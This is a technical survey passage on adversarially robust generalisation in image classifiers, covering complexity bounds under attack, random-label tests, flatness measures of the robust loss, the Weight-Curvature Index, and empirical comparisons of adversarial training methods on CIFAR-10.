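$$\text{robust gap}\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(b+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi(w)}{n}}\right),\qquad \Phi(w)=\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\ \sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}$$

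where $b$ limits the size of an image and $\|W_i\|_F$ is the root of the summed squares of a layer's weights. The only change from the standard bound is that $b+\epsilon$ replaces $b$. When the limit applies to each pixel value and the values run from 0 to 1, $b$ is 1 and ε = 8/255 is about 0.03, so the adversary raises the bound by roughly 3%. (A factor of $\sqrt d$ also appears in this version, but it is there without an adversary too.)

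The linear bound behaves similarly on images. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, the complexity without an adversary is around $0.5\,W\sqrt{d/n}$, so the term with ε adds only about 6%. This increase cannot account for the much larger gap in adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in $\Phi(w)$ instead, meaning that adversarial training may produce networks with larger norms. Norms could then still explain the difference, but the random-label test casts some doubt on this, because the product of spectral norms, the main component of $\Phi(w)$, was one of the measures that failed.

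Two papers from 2026 also dispute that the adversary adds much. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the difference between the robust and the clean Rademacher complexity of a network. For a plain network of $k$ layers, with activations whose slope is at most 1, the bound is

$$\big|\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rob}}-\mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}}\big|\;\le\;\epsilon\,\max_w\prod_{i=1}^{k}\|W_i\|$$

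Width and input dimension no longer appear. Depth does not appear explicitly either, although the product still has one factor per layer.

However, the bound shrinks only if ε does, rather than like $1/\sqrt n$ as the training set grows. Chu lets ε fall at the rate $n^{-1/d}$. For MNIST images, which have $d = 784$ pixels, halving ε would take $2^{784}$ times as many images. In adversarial training, ε is fixed in advance, so more data does not improve the bound.

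Chu also trained convolutional networks adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper, and it was larger for images shrunk to 196 pixels than for images enlarged to 3,136. Yin and colleagues had found the opposite trend for linear classifiers at the same image sizes. Their resizing method may have contributed, because it kept the Euclidean norm of each image constant, which halves the pixel values whenever the number of pixels quadruples. With ε unchanged, the attack becomes stronger relative to the image. The two experiments also used different kinds of model, so they do not settle whether dimension matters for deep networks.

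*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that an adversary can at most double the Rademacher complexity of the squared-error loss for the class of all predictors with outputs between −1 and 1 that change no faster than a fixed rate $L$. Across the allowed alterations of an image, the worst squared error occurs where the prediction is either highest or lowest. As a function of the original image, the highest prediction also changes no faster than $L$, and so does the lowest. The robust loss is therefore the larger of two clean losses from the same class, and taking the larger of two losses at most adds their complexities.

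This result does not cover cross-entropy. It also applies to the whole function class, while training selects functions with small loss. When More and colleagues restricted their analysis to such functions, the size of the alteration did affect their lower bound on how steep a function must be to fit noisy data too closely.

These results weaken the theoretical argument against complexity measures, but not the random-label result. If the adversary adds little complexity in principle, there is less theoretical reason to expect a measure that works in standard training to fail in adversarial training.

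### From random labels to true ones

If a measure fails the random-label test, a lower value of that measure does not always mean a smaller robust gap. The measure could still be useful for ranking networks trained on true labels.

The twelve TRADES networks above form 66 pairs, of which 36 pair a true-label network with a random-label one and 30 pair two networks of the same kind. A measure that got all 36 mixed pairs wrong and the other 30 right would fail the test completely, and its Kendall's τ over all twelve networks would be (30 − 36)/66, or about −0.09. Among the six true-label networks, however, its τ would be a perfect 1, so it would be very useful for choosing between real training methods.

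By the same arithmetic, passing is only limited evidence in favour of flatness. A measure that separates the two groups perfectly but orders networks within each group at random has an expected τ of 36/66, or about 0.55, over the twelve networks. It would not help to choose among the true-label networks, whose gaps range from 48.1 to 62.2 points.

The comparison is also weak because the networks did not all fit their training data equally well. Robust training accuracy was at least 97.0% with true labels, but only 69.6% for the random-label network with both data augmentation and weight decay. A measure that depends on training loss might separate some of these networks only because they fit their training data differently. Jiang and colleagues had avoided this problem.

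Dong and colleagues give the best reply elsewhere in their work, where they argue that adversarial training on true labels also involves memorising noise. Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that, once altered, they no longer justify full confidence in their label, but standard practice still trains the network towards full confidence. Dong and colleagues propose that networks memorise these labels late in training, and that this causes robust overfitting.

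Robust overfitting did not occur when ε was small, as one would expect if large perturbations make the labels unreliable. The same training images also tended to be hard for different networks. Kendall's τ between robust losses on the training images was 0.85 for two networks trained from different random seeds and 0.78 for two networks with different architectures.

A penalty that keeps each prediction close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image discourages overconfidence. With this penalty, the robust test accuracy of a ResNet-18 against ten steps of PGD fell by only one point after its peak, from 55.8% to 54.8%. Without it, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9%.

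If this account is right, a network late in ordinary adversarial training resembles one trained on random labels, so a measure that cannot detect memorised random labels would probably miss robust overfitting too. That makes the failure of the three measures more worrying than the test alone would suggest, but this is an inference. Some direct evidence supports the concern for the spectral norm, which also had the wrong sign among the standard networks of Jiang and colleagues, all trained on true labels. Settling the question for adversarial training requires many networks adversarially trained on true labels, such as the 1,344 on which Kim and colleagues later tested weight norms.

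## Why a flat robust loss might generalise better

In the random-label experiments of Dong and colleagues, flatness of the robust loss did better than the other three measures. The usual argument for flatness is geometric and predates adversarial training. The training loss and the test loss are surfaces over the space of all possible weights, and they differ slightly because they are computed on different images. Training settles at a low point of the training surface, and the test loss is the height of the other surface at the same weights. If that point lies in a wide, flat valley, a small mismatch between the surfaces raises the test loss only slightly, but in a narrow, steep valley the same mismatch can raise it a lot. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2016) used this argument to explain why training with large batches, which tends to end in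 sharp minima, produced networks that generalised worse.

Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, turned the picture into a formula. If training ends at weights $w$ and the nearest minimum of the test loss is at $w+s$, then for a small shift $s$

$$L_{\text{test}}(w)\;\approx\;L_{\text{test}}(w+s)+\tfrac12\,s^{\top}C\,s$$

where $C$ is the Hessian of the test loss at its minimum, that is, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Along a single direction the extra loss is half the curvature times the squared shift. A shift of 0.1 costs 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but only 0.02 where it is 4. Nobody knows the shift during training, so the safe course is low curvature in every direction.

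The argument tacitly assumes that the test loss surface is approximately the training loss surface shifted by a small change in the weights, which *ZENITH* (2026) writes as $L_{\text{test}}(w)\approx L_{\text{train}}(w+\Delta w)$. The surfaces could differ in other ways. For example, if the test loss were higher than the training loss by the same amount everywhere, flatness would not affect the gap.

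The premise fails for a network that has memorised random labels. Its training loss is close to zero, but on new images with random labels, no weights can bring the expected loss below that of assigning every class equal probability. Shifting the training loss surface therefore cannot produce the expected loss surface, so the geometric argument does not apply to the flat memorising networks that Qiao and Wang constructed.

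Bradley and colleagues tested the formula on a VGG16 and a ResNet-10, both with standard training. The test minima were near the training minima, and the formula predicted the test loss well. When they increased the noise in training, curvature fell in both networks, but the shift between the minima grew in the VGG16 and shrank in the ResNet-10. Two networks with the same curvature can therefore differ in how much their loss rises from training to test.

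The premise is harder to justify for adversarial training than for standard training because the generalisation gap is much larger. During robust overfitting, a network moves away from weights with a lower robust test loss, and it may move too far for a second-order formula to apply.

Even in small networks, flatness is only sometimes linked to generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and proved that flatness implies generalisation for some architectures and data. For others, some of the flattest networks generalised badly, and in some of those cases algorithms that minimise sharpness still found networks that generalised well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat networks generalise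 perfectly.

### Measuring flatness under attack

Stutz and colleagues defined two measures of flatness for the robust loss. Both rely on a neighbourhood of permitted weight changes $\nu$, whose size in each layer $l$ is relative to the weights already there:

$$B_\xi(w)=\big\{\nu:\ \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } l\big\}$$

Average-case flatness is the mean rise in the robust loss over random changes from this neighbourhood, and worst-case flatness is the largest rise:

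$$\text{average-case}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu\in B_\xi(w)}\big[L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)\big]-L_{\text{rob}}(w)$$

$$\text{worst-case}=\max_{\nu\in B_\xi(w)}L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)-L_{\text{rob}}(w)$$

Both measures are larger for sharper networks, despite their names. Subtracting $L_{\text{rob}}(w)$ prevents a network from counting as sharp only because its loss is high. The average-case measure uses $\xi=0.5$, which permits changes half as large as the weights themselves, because random changes mostly miss the harmful directions. For the worst-case measure, $\xi=0.003$ is enough to raise the loss steeply.

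In *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele compute average-case and worst-case flatness. For the average case, they draw ten random weight changes for each batch of 128 images and attack each altered network with twenty steps of PGD. For the worst case, they search jointly for harmful changes to the weights and images, using twenty steps and ten restarts. They normally use the first 1,000 test images, so this form of the measure needs held-out data, unlike most indicators.

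The attack must be rerun after every weight change because $L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)$ contains its own maximum over image alterations, and the worst alteration for $w$ need not be the worst for $w+\nu$. Suppose a linear classifier gives one pixel a weight of 0.01 and the attacker darkens that pixel to lower the score. If the weight changes to −0.01, the darker pixel raises the score instead. Reusing the old alterations can only underestimate the robust loss at the new weights, which makes the surface look flatter than it is. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, blame this mistake for the failure of two earlier attempts to connect flatness with the robust gap.

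For the same reason, flatness of the clean loss differs from flatness of the robust loss. Consider a linear classifier for handwritten digits and 100 border pixels that are black (value 0) in every image. Changing their weights from 0 to −0.1 doesn't change the score of any unaltered image, so the clean loss is perfectly flat in this direction. But an attacker who can brighten each pixel by 0.3 can then lower an image's score by a further 3, so the robust loss may rise a lot. Across the networks that Stutz and colleagues studied, average-case flatness of the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with 0.27 for average-case flatness of the clean loss.

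### Rescaling the weights

The neighbourhood is relative because of an objection by Dinh and colleagues (2017) in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, doubling the weights of one layer doubles its outputs, and halving the weights of the next layer restores the original predictions. Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily sharp.

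Different weights can define the same function but give the loss very different curvature. For example, suppose that a network computes $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$, that the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and that the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with product 1 fits the example perfectly and defines the same function. At these weights, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction, is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1).

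For every flat network that generalises well, there is a sharp one that makes identical predictions. A worst-case measure with a fixed radius has the same weakness. If a layer's weights are small enough, a change within that radius can set them all to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input. A measure based on the volume of the surrounding low-loss region fails because every non-trivial minimum of a ReLU network is infinitely flat by that standard.

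Stutz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on their adversarially trained ResNet-18. They multiplied the weights and biases of all its convolutional layers by 2, or by 0.5. A batch-normalisation layer follows each of these layers and brings its outputs to a standard mean and spread, which cancels the factor. They computed the Hessian from the clean loss and the two flatness measures from the robust loss:

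| Convolutional layers | Robust test error | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 62.8% | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Original | 62.8% | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 62.8% | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The eigenvalues follow the theory closely. Doubling the weights stretches the surface horizontally by a factor of two, which divides its second derivatives by four, so an eigenvalue of 1990 should fall to 497.5. Measured by their largest eigenvalue, these three networks differ sixteenfold in sharpness, even though they behave identically.

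The two flatness measures barely change, because the neighbourhood grows with the weights. If a layer doubles from $w$ to $2w$, the permitted changes double from $\nu$ to $2\nu$, and the altered layer is $2w+2\nu=2(w+\nu)$. Batch normalisation or a halved next layer cancels the 2, so each altered network has the same loss as its counterpart in the original neighbourhood, and the mean and maximum losses stay the same. The small differences in the table come from random sampling. Retraining the network makes a much bigger difference. A second run of the same recipe had a worst-case flatness of 5.1.

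This reply covers only the rescaling of whole layers. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) pointed out in *Normalized Flat Minima* that one can also rescale a single hidden unit, for example by multiplying its incoming weights by a thousand and dividing its outgoing weights by a thousand. The predictions stay the same, but the unit's incoming weights now make up most of the layer's size, so the relative limit allows far larger changes to the layer's other units. The per-weight limit of Andriushchenko and colleagues avoids this problem.

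Dinh and colleagues also object more generally that the same set of networks can be described with different coordinates in place of the weights, and that a suitable choice makes almost any minimum flat or sharp. They make a parallel point about the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Bradley and colleagues reply that the extra loss in their formula, $\tfrac12 s^{\top}Cs$, does not depend on the coordinates, because the shift $s$ between the training and test minima changes in a way that cancels the change in the curvature $C$. Curvature becomes arbitrary only when the shift is left out. Using a relative neighbourhood in effect brings the shift back in, by assuming that its size is proportional to the size of each layer's weights.

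### Combining curvature with the size of the weights

PAC-Bayes theory supports flatness without assuming that the two surfaces are shifted copies of each other. It bounds the average loss of a cloud of networks instead of the loss of one. The prior $P$ is a distribution over weights that represents what one would guess before seeing the training data. The posterior $Q$ is a distribution that forms a cloud around the trained weights. The further $Q$ is from $P$, the weaker the bound. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), pointed out that sharpness controls only one of two terms in such a bound and must be balanced against another quantity, such as a weight norm.

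Tsuzuku and colleagues found a way to combine the two for the clean loss. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, carried the derivation over to the robust loss. It starts from a standard bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim Q}\big[L^{\text{test}}_{\text{rob}}(w')\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim Q}\big[L^{\text{train}}_{\text{rob}}(w')\big]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+c,\qquad c=\frac{\lambda M^2}{8n}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac1\eta$$

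Here the test loss is the expected loss on new data, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, $\lambda$ is a positive constant, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so strictly the bound applies only to a capped version of it.

The next step is to get from the cloud back to the trained network $w$. Adding and subtracting the losses of $w$ gives

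$$L^{\text{test}}_{\text{rob}}(w)-L^{\text{train}}_{\text{rob}}(w)\;\le\;A+V+\frac1\lambda\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+c$$

$$A=L^{\text{test}}_{\text{rob}}(w)-\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L^{\text{test}}_{\text{rob}}(w')\big],\qquad V=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L^{\text{train}}_{\text{rob}}(w')\big]-L^{\text{train}}_{\text{rob}}(w)$$

$V$ is the average-case flatness of the robust training loss under random weight noise drawn from $Q$. Xu and Zhang set $A$ aside and work out the other two terms.

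They give both clouds a Gaussian shape with the same variance $\sigma_k^2$ in layer $k$. The prior has its centre at zero and the posterior at the trained weights $W_k$. The divergence is then

$$\frac1\lambda\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_k\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}$$

up to a constant. Wider clouds overlap more, so this term falls as the variance rises. A prior should not depend on the training data, but one can fix a finite list of candidate variances in advance and choose among them after training, at the price of a further constant.

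For $V$, they approximate the loss around $w$ by a quadratic. The noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so the slope of the surface cancels out on average and only the curvature remains:

$$V\;\lesssim\;\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,\text{Tr}(H_k)$$

$\text{Tr}(H_k)$ is the trace of the Hessian for layer $k$, the sum of the curvatures in all its directions. This term rises with the variance. (An exact expansion has a factor of ½ here, which would multiply the final result by the same constant for every network.)

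Any choice of variance gives a valid trade-off, so the best bound comes from the variance that minimises the sum. For one layer, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma_k^2=\sqrt{\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\,\text{Tr}(H_k)}}$$

At this point the two terms are equal. Suppose that the squared norm is 100, the trace is 4 and $\lambda$ is 50:

| Variance | Weight-norm term | Curvature term | Sum |
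|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

Substituting the best variance into every layer turns the sum of the two terms into $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times

$$\text{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\text{Tr}(H_k)}$$

Xu and Zhang call this the Weight-Curvature Index. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the robust gap. The layer in the example contributes $\sqrt{100\times4}=20$.

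If we double that layer's weights and batch normalisation or the next layer cancels the change, the squared norm rises fourfold to 400, the trace falls by three quarters to 1, and the contribution stays at 20. The best variance rises from 0.5 to 2, so the standard deviation of the noise doubles along with the weights. Relative noise therefore follows from the bound, whereas Stutz and colleagues built it into their definition.

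Fixing the variance in advance loses this invariance to rescaling. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) fixes it for the robust loss and obtains a weighted sum of the squared weight norm and the Hessian trace. This sum changes under rescaling, but it is less vulnerable than the trace alone because rescaling that reduces one part often increases the other (*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, 2026).

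### How much the derivation supports

Xu and Zhang drop $A$, arguing that it shrinks together with $V$. $A$ is the negative of the average-case flatness of the robust *test* loss. Stutz and colleagues found positive values for that flatness on test images, 1.21 in their baseline. For noise like theirs, $A$ is therefore negative, and dropping it keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. The full bound contains flatness on training data minus flatness on test data, so if a network is equally sharp on both, the two terms cancel and its sharpness adds nothing to the bound. The derivation shows that a low index guarantees a better bound, but not that a high index produces a larger gap.

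The bound is also far too loose to guarantee anything about a real network. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. With Gaussian noise half as large as the weights in each layer, the divergence between the two clouds is twice the number of weights, or 22 million. The version of the bound that Wu and colleagues use for robust error includes a term equal to four times the square root of the ratio of the divergence to the number of training images. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that term is about 84, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. When the noise is relative to the weights, the term is the same for all networks of one architecture, so their ranking depends on flatness alone.

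Wu and colleagues extend the PAC-Bayes argument to worst-case flatness, since the average rise in loss over a neighbourhood cannot exceed the largest rise. That holds when both measures use the same neighbourhood, but in practice the worst-case measure uses a radius more than a hundred times smaller. PAC-Bayes theory therefore supports average-case flatness more directly.

The square root in the index requires a positive trace. Tsuzuku and colleagues assume this in their derivation, but in their computations they replace negative curvatures with zero. The assumption is probably mild, because in the ResNet-18 of Stutz and colleagues the most negative eigenvalue was only 9% of the size of the largest positive one, although this was again for the clean loss. Xu and Zhang also write the same image alteration before and after the weight change. If they actually hold it fixed when they compute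 the Hessian, the index underestimates the curvature of the robust loss.

More seriously, the index has the same flaw as other curvature measures in Qiao and Wang's theorem. If a network classifies every altered training image correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large factor raises the weight norm only in proportion to that factor but shrinks the curvature exponentially, so the index goes to zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoided this by scaling each image's scores to a standard spread before computing the loss.

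With that correction and separate variances for rows and columns, their own measure came close to passing the random-label test in standard training. Across 100 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% random labels, its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the plain Hessian trace. Much of that correlation comes from separating networks trained with different amounts of label noise.

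### The index during adversarial training

Xu and Zhang tested their index on a PreAct ResNet-18, trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs using ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. The index followed the same trend as the gaps in robust loss and robust error, most clearly during robust overfitting. This also held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they added a weight penalty or either of two kinds of data augmentation. The weight norms mattered most early in training, and the Hessian trace after the learning rate fell at epoch 100.

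These curves compare one network with itself at different epochs, and Xu and Zhang give no correlation coefficient. Any quantity that keeps rising after epoch 100 would look similar, including the epoch number. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the index can rank networks trained in different ways. The index also fluctuated strongly, and Xu and Zhang could not explain why. Their appendix defines the generalisation gap as the difference between standard and robust error, not between test and training error, so it is not entirely clear what the curves show.

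A second experiment used the index to control training on CIFAR-10. After epoch 100, the training program adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. Xu and Zhang compared this with six existing schedules, including the one from Rice and colleagues that serves as the baseline:

| Learning-rate schedule | Best robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
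| Baseline | 53.04% | 46.35% |
| Cyclic | 52.02% | 50.85% |
| Controlled by the index | 53.80% | 52.98% |

The index-controlled schedule almost eliminated robust overfitting. Its final accuracy is about what the baseline reaches at its best epoch, so stopping the baseline early would achieve nearly the same result in much less time, since computing the index made training between six and seven times slower. It is also unclear whether the index itself was responsible. Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, which suggests that the index's exact value mattered little. A run with the same sequence of learning rates, fixed in advance, would show whether the index contributed anything beyond a good schedule, but Xu and Zhang do not report one.

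## Evidence that flatness tracks robust generalisation

Xu and Zhang tracked flatness during training, one network at a time. Most of the evidence for flatness as an indicator comes from two earlier studies that also compared networks trained by different methods. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang plotted the robust loss around the trained weights and found that the surface was steeper when the robust generalisation gap was larger. A year later, Stutz and colleagues measured flatness in more than 70 networks and found that it correlated closely with robust test loss.

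### The surface sharpens as the gap opens

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD. To examine the loss surface, they moved the weights in small steps along a random direction, ran a new attack at each step and plotted the robust loss. The flatter the surface, the wider and shallower the curve. The curves were similar across ten random directions.

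Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Until then, robust accuracy was similar on training and test images, and the curves were very flat. After that, the gap widened as the curves steepened. By the end, robust accuracy was 84% on training images but only 43% on test images. The same pattern appeared in two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under a different kind of limit on the alterations, and with two other learning-rate schedules.

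Wu and colleagues then compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, MART, early stopping and a method that uses extra unlabelled images. All four had smaller gaps and flatter curves than plain adversarial training, and the smaller a method's gap, the flatter its curve. Early stopping had the smallest gap and the flattest curve but not the best robust test accuracy, because the network had only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images when training stopped. They concluded that flatness reduces the gap, but improves test robustness only if the network has fitted its training data well.

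This evidence comes from plots of a handful of networks, without a measure of flatness or a correlation coefficient, and plots can mislead. Stutz and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser and a batch size of 8 both made their network more robust without making its surface look flatter. A network trained with Wu and colleagues' method for flattening the surface looked flat in random directions but particularly sharp in harmful ones. Scaling also affects how flat a surface looks. Wu and colleagues scaled their random directions separately for each filter, a small group of weights within a layer. In the baseline network of Stutz and colleagues, this made the steps about a third shorter than scaling by whole layers, so the same surface looked flatter.

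### Measuring flatness across training methods

Stutz and colleagues therefore computed the average-case and worst-case flatness of the robust loss for every network. Their baseline was the ResNet-18 of the running example, trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD. They changed one part of its training at a time:

- **The objective:** TRADES, MART, an added task of recognising rotated images, or random errors in the training labels.
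- **The data:** extra unlabelled images, or AutoAugment, a set of strong image distortions.
- **The optimisation:** other learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, averaging of the weights over training, or limits on their size.
- **The network:** smooth activation functions in place of ReLU.

They tried several settings for most methods. They trained every network to the end, without early stopping, and tested it on 1,000 test images. They estimated robust loss with twenty steps of PGD from ten random starts, and robust error with AutoAttack. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it, so it does not maximise the loss.

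Across all their networks, average-case flatness had a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, of 0.85 with robust test loss. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.87. The link was visible for random weight changes from a quarter of the size of the weights up to their full size. Worst-case flatness was a weaker guide, with a Pearson correlation of 0.54. It depends more on the permitted size of the weight change, and it also varies more when the same recipe is run again. (The main text gives that size as 0.00075 of the weights, but the published values match the 0.003 in the supplement, so it is unclear which one the 0.54 refers to.)

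Seven of the networks give an idea of the range. Lower flatness values mean flatter surfaces:

| Training method | Robust test error | Robust training error | Robust test loss | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 1.18 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 47.9% | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Method of Wu and colleagues | 54.3% | 43.1% | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
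| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 1.74 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 1.59 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 60.0% | 5.6% | 3.81 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Baseline | 62.8% | 10.7% | 3.91 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

The relationship usually also held within a single method. For example, as the penalty on large weights rose from zero to 0.05 in four steps, the average-case flatness measure and robust test loss both fell at every step, from 2.53 to 0.51 and from 4.17 to 1.65 respectively.

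### Robust loss, robust error and the bend at 2.3

The correlations of 0.85 and 0.87 are with robust loss, although robust error is usually what matters in practice. Stutz and colleagues preferred the loss because error doesn't reflect how confident a wrong answer is. For example, if a network gives the class "cat" a probability of 0.001 for an altered image of a cat, the loss is 6.9. If better training raises the probability to 0.05, the loss falls to 3.0, but the network still misclassifies the image.

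When a network's average robust loss was above 2.3, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of ten classes, the loss could fall a long way with little effect on robust error, mainly because the network assigned less probability to its wrong answers. Below 2.3, lower loss went with lower error. A plot of error against loss therefore bends near a loss of 2.3, and a plot of error against flatness has the same bend.

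Two ways of softening the training labels illustrate this. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class to, say, 0.8 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Label noise gives a random label to 20% of the images in each batch, which produces almost the same targets on average.

| Training method | Robust test loss | Robust test error | Average-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
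| Baseline | 3.91 | 62.8% | 1.21 |
| Label smoothing, 0.2 | 2.26 | 62.4% | 0.69 |
| Label noise, 0.2 | 1.89 | 59.5% | 0.39 |

Label smoothing cut the loss by more than 40% and made the loss surface much flatter, but it hardly changed how often attacks succeeded.

### Exceptions

The network with SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, was sharper than the baseline on the average-case measure (1.71 against 1.21) but had a lower robust test error. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find wide low-loss regions, produced the flattest network in the table, but that network's robust test error ranked in the middle.

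In both cases, flatness correctly indicated whether the gap would be larger or smaller than the baseline's, but it did not do the same for robust error. SiLU had a sharper surface than the baseline and fitted the training data so closely that its gap was slightly larger, at 54.4 points compared with 52.1. The gap for Entropy-SGD was only 12.5 points. Its robust error was mediocre partly because it misclassified 25.4% of unaltered test images, compared with 20.2% for the baseline.

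Other exceptions in the full results of Stutz and colleagues are harder to explain. The network trained with a batch size of 8 was sharper than the baseline on both measures (1.55 and 12.27), yet it had a lower robust loss (2.22), a lower robust error (58.2%) and about half the gap. With weight clipping, which keeps every weight within fixed limits, tighter limits improved robustness but worsened average-case flatness, the reverse of the usual pattern. The loosest limits gave an average-case value of 0, the lowest in the study, and a robust error of 60.4%.

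Worst-case flatness did improve as the clipping limits tightened. Stutz and colleagues concluded that a successful method needs at least some flatness, either average-case or worst-case. This is much weaker than saying that flatness ranks networks, because a method can meet the requirement on either measure. Even so, the network with a batch size of 8 fits poorly, because it was more robust than the baseline but less flat on both measures.

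### How closely the networks fitted their training data

A simpler number than flatness might predict the same results. The networks ended training with very different robust training errors, from 3.2% to 47.9% among the 19 methods in the main comparison. The published values for the 19 methods give these rank correlations (Kendall's τ):

| Target | Average-case flatness | Robust training error |
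|---|---|---|
| Robust test loss | 0.66 | −0.70 |
| Robust test error | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| Robust generalisation gap | 0.67 | −0.91 |

Average-case flatness predicts the generalisation gap well by the standards of this literature. But robust training error, which can be measured without changing the weights, predicts loss and error about as well and the gap much better. Its advantage on the gap is partly arithmetic. The gap is test error minus training error, so a network that has not fitted its training data cannot have a very large gap, and training error varies about three times as much as test error.

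Stutz and colleagues observed that successful methods avoid robust overfitting largely by preventing the network from fitting the training images completely, and proposed that strong regularisation works because it leads to flatter minima. Alternatively, a close fit to the training data may cause both the sharpness and the large robust generalisation gap. Comparing networks with equal robust training loss would help separate the two explanations.

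Extreme scores are one plausible link between a close fit and a sharp surface. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) studies the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin under the worst allowed alteration. This average is large when a network is confidently wrong on some images. The paper proves that it gives an upper bound on the mismatch between the network's confidence and its accuracy and, under a further condition, on an approximation to the largest curvature of the loss. During robust overfitting, confident mistakes on test images could therefore allow high loss and high curvature together. However, these are only upper bounds, and the paper's experiments used standard training.

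The main results also rely on flatness measured on test images. When Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness on 1,000 training images instead, it still predicted robust test loss, but less closely.

### Overfitting, early stopping and published models

The baseline's training run agrees with the plots of Wu and colleagues. Its robust test loss began to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 60, and both average-case and worst-case flatness decreased at the same time. Methods that avoided robust overfitting, such as training with extra unlabelled images, also avoided this loss of flatness. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also tracked overfitting within this run but did not predict which of several methods was more robust, so an indicator that tracks one network through training can fail to rank different networks.

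Early stopping led to flatter minima in every case where it improved robustness. For the baseline, it lowered robust test loss from 3.91 to 1.53. It also changed the order of the methods. Stutz and colleagues had divided the 19 methods into three groups by their robust test error at the end of training:

| Group | Mean robust error at the end | Mean robust error with early stopping | Mean average-case flatness at the end |
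|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.40 |
| Average | 58.7% | 56.0% | 0.69 |
| Poor | 61.0% | 54.4% | 1.21 |

With early stopping, the poor group did better than the average group and almost as well as the good one. The flatness values in the table therefore mostly separate methods that overfitted badly from those that did not, and are much less useful for identifying the best method when training stops at the right time.

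Eight published models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, were also all flatter and more robust than the baseline. Their average-case flatness ranged from 0.08 to 0.70 and their robust test loss from 1.02 to 1.98. Their developers had used early stopping, and most were larger than a ResNet-18. Stutz and colleagues took the comparison with the baseline as confirmation of their results.

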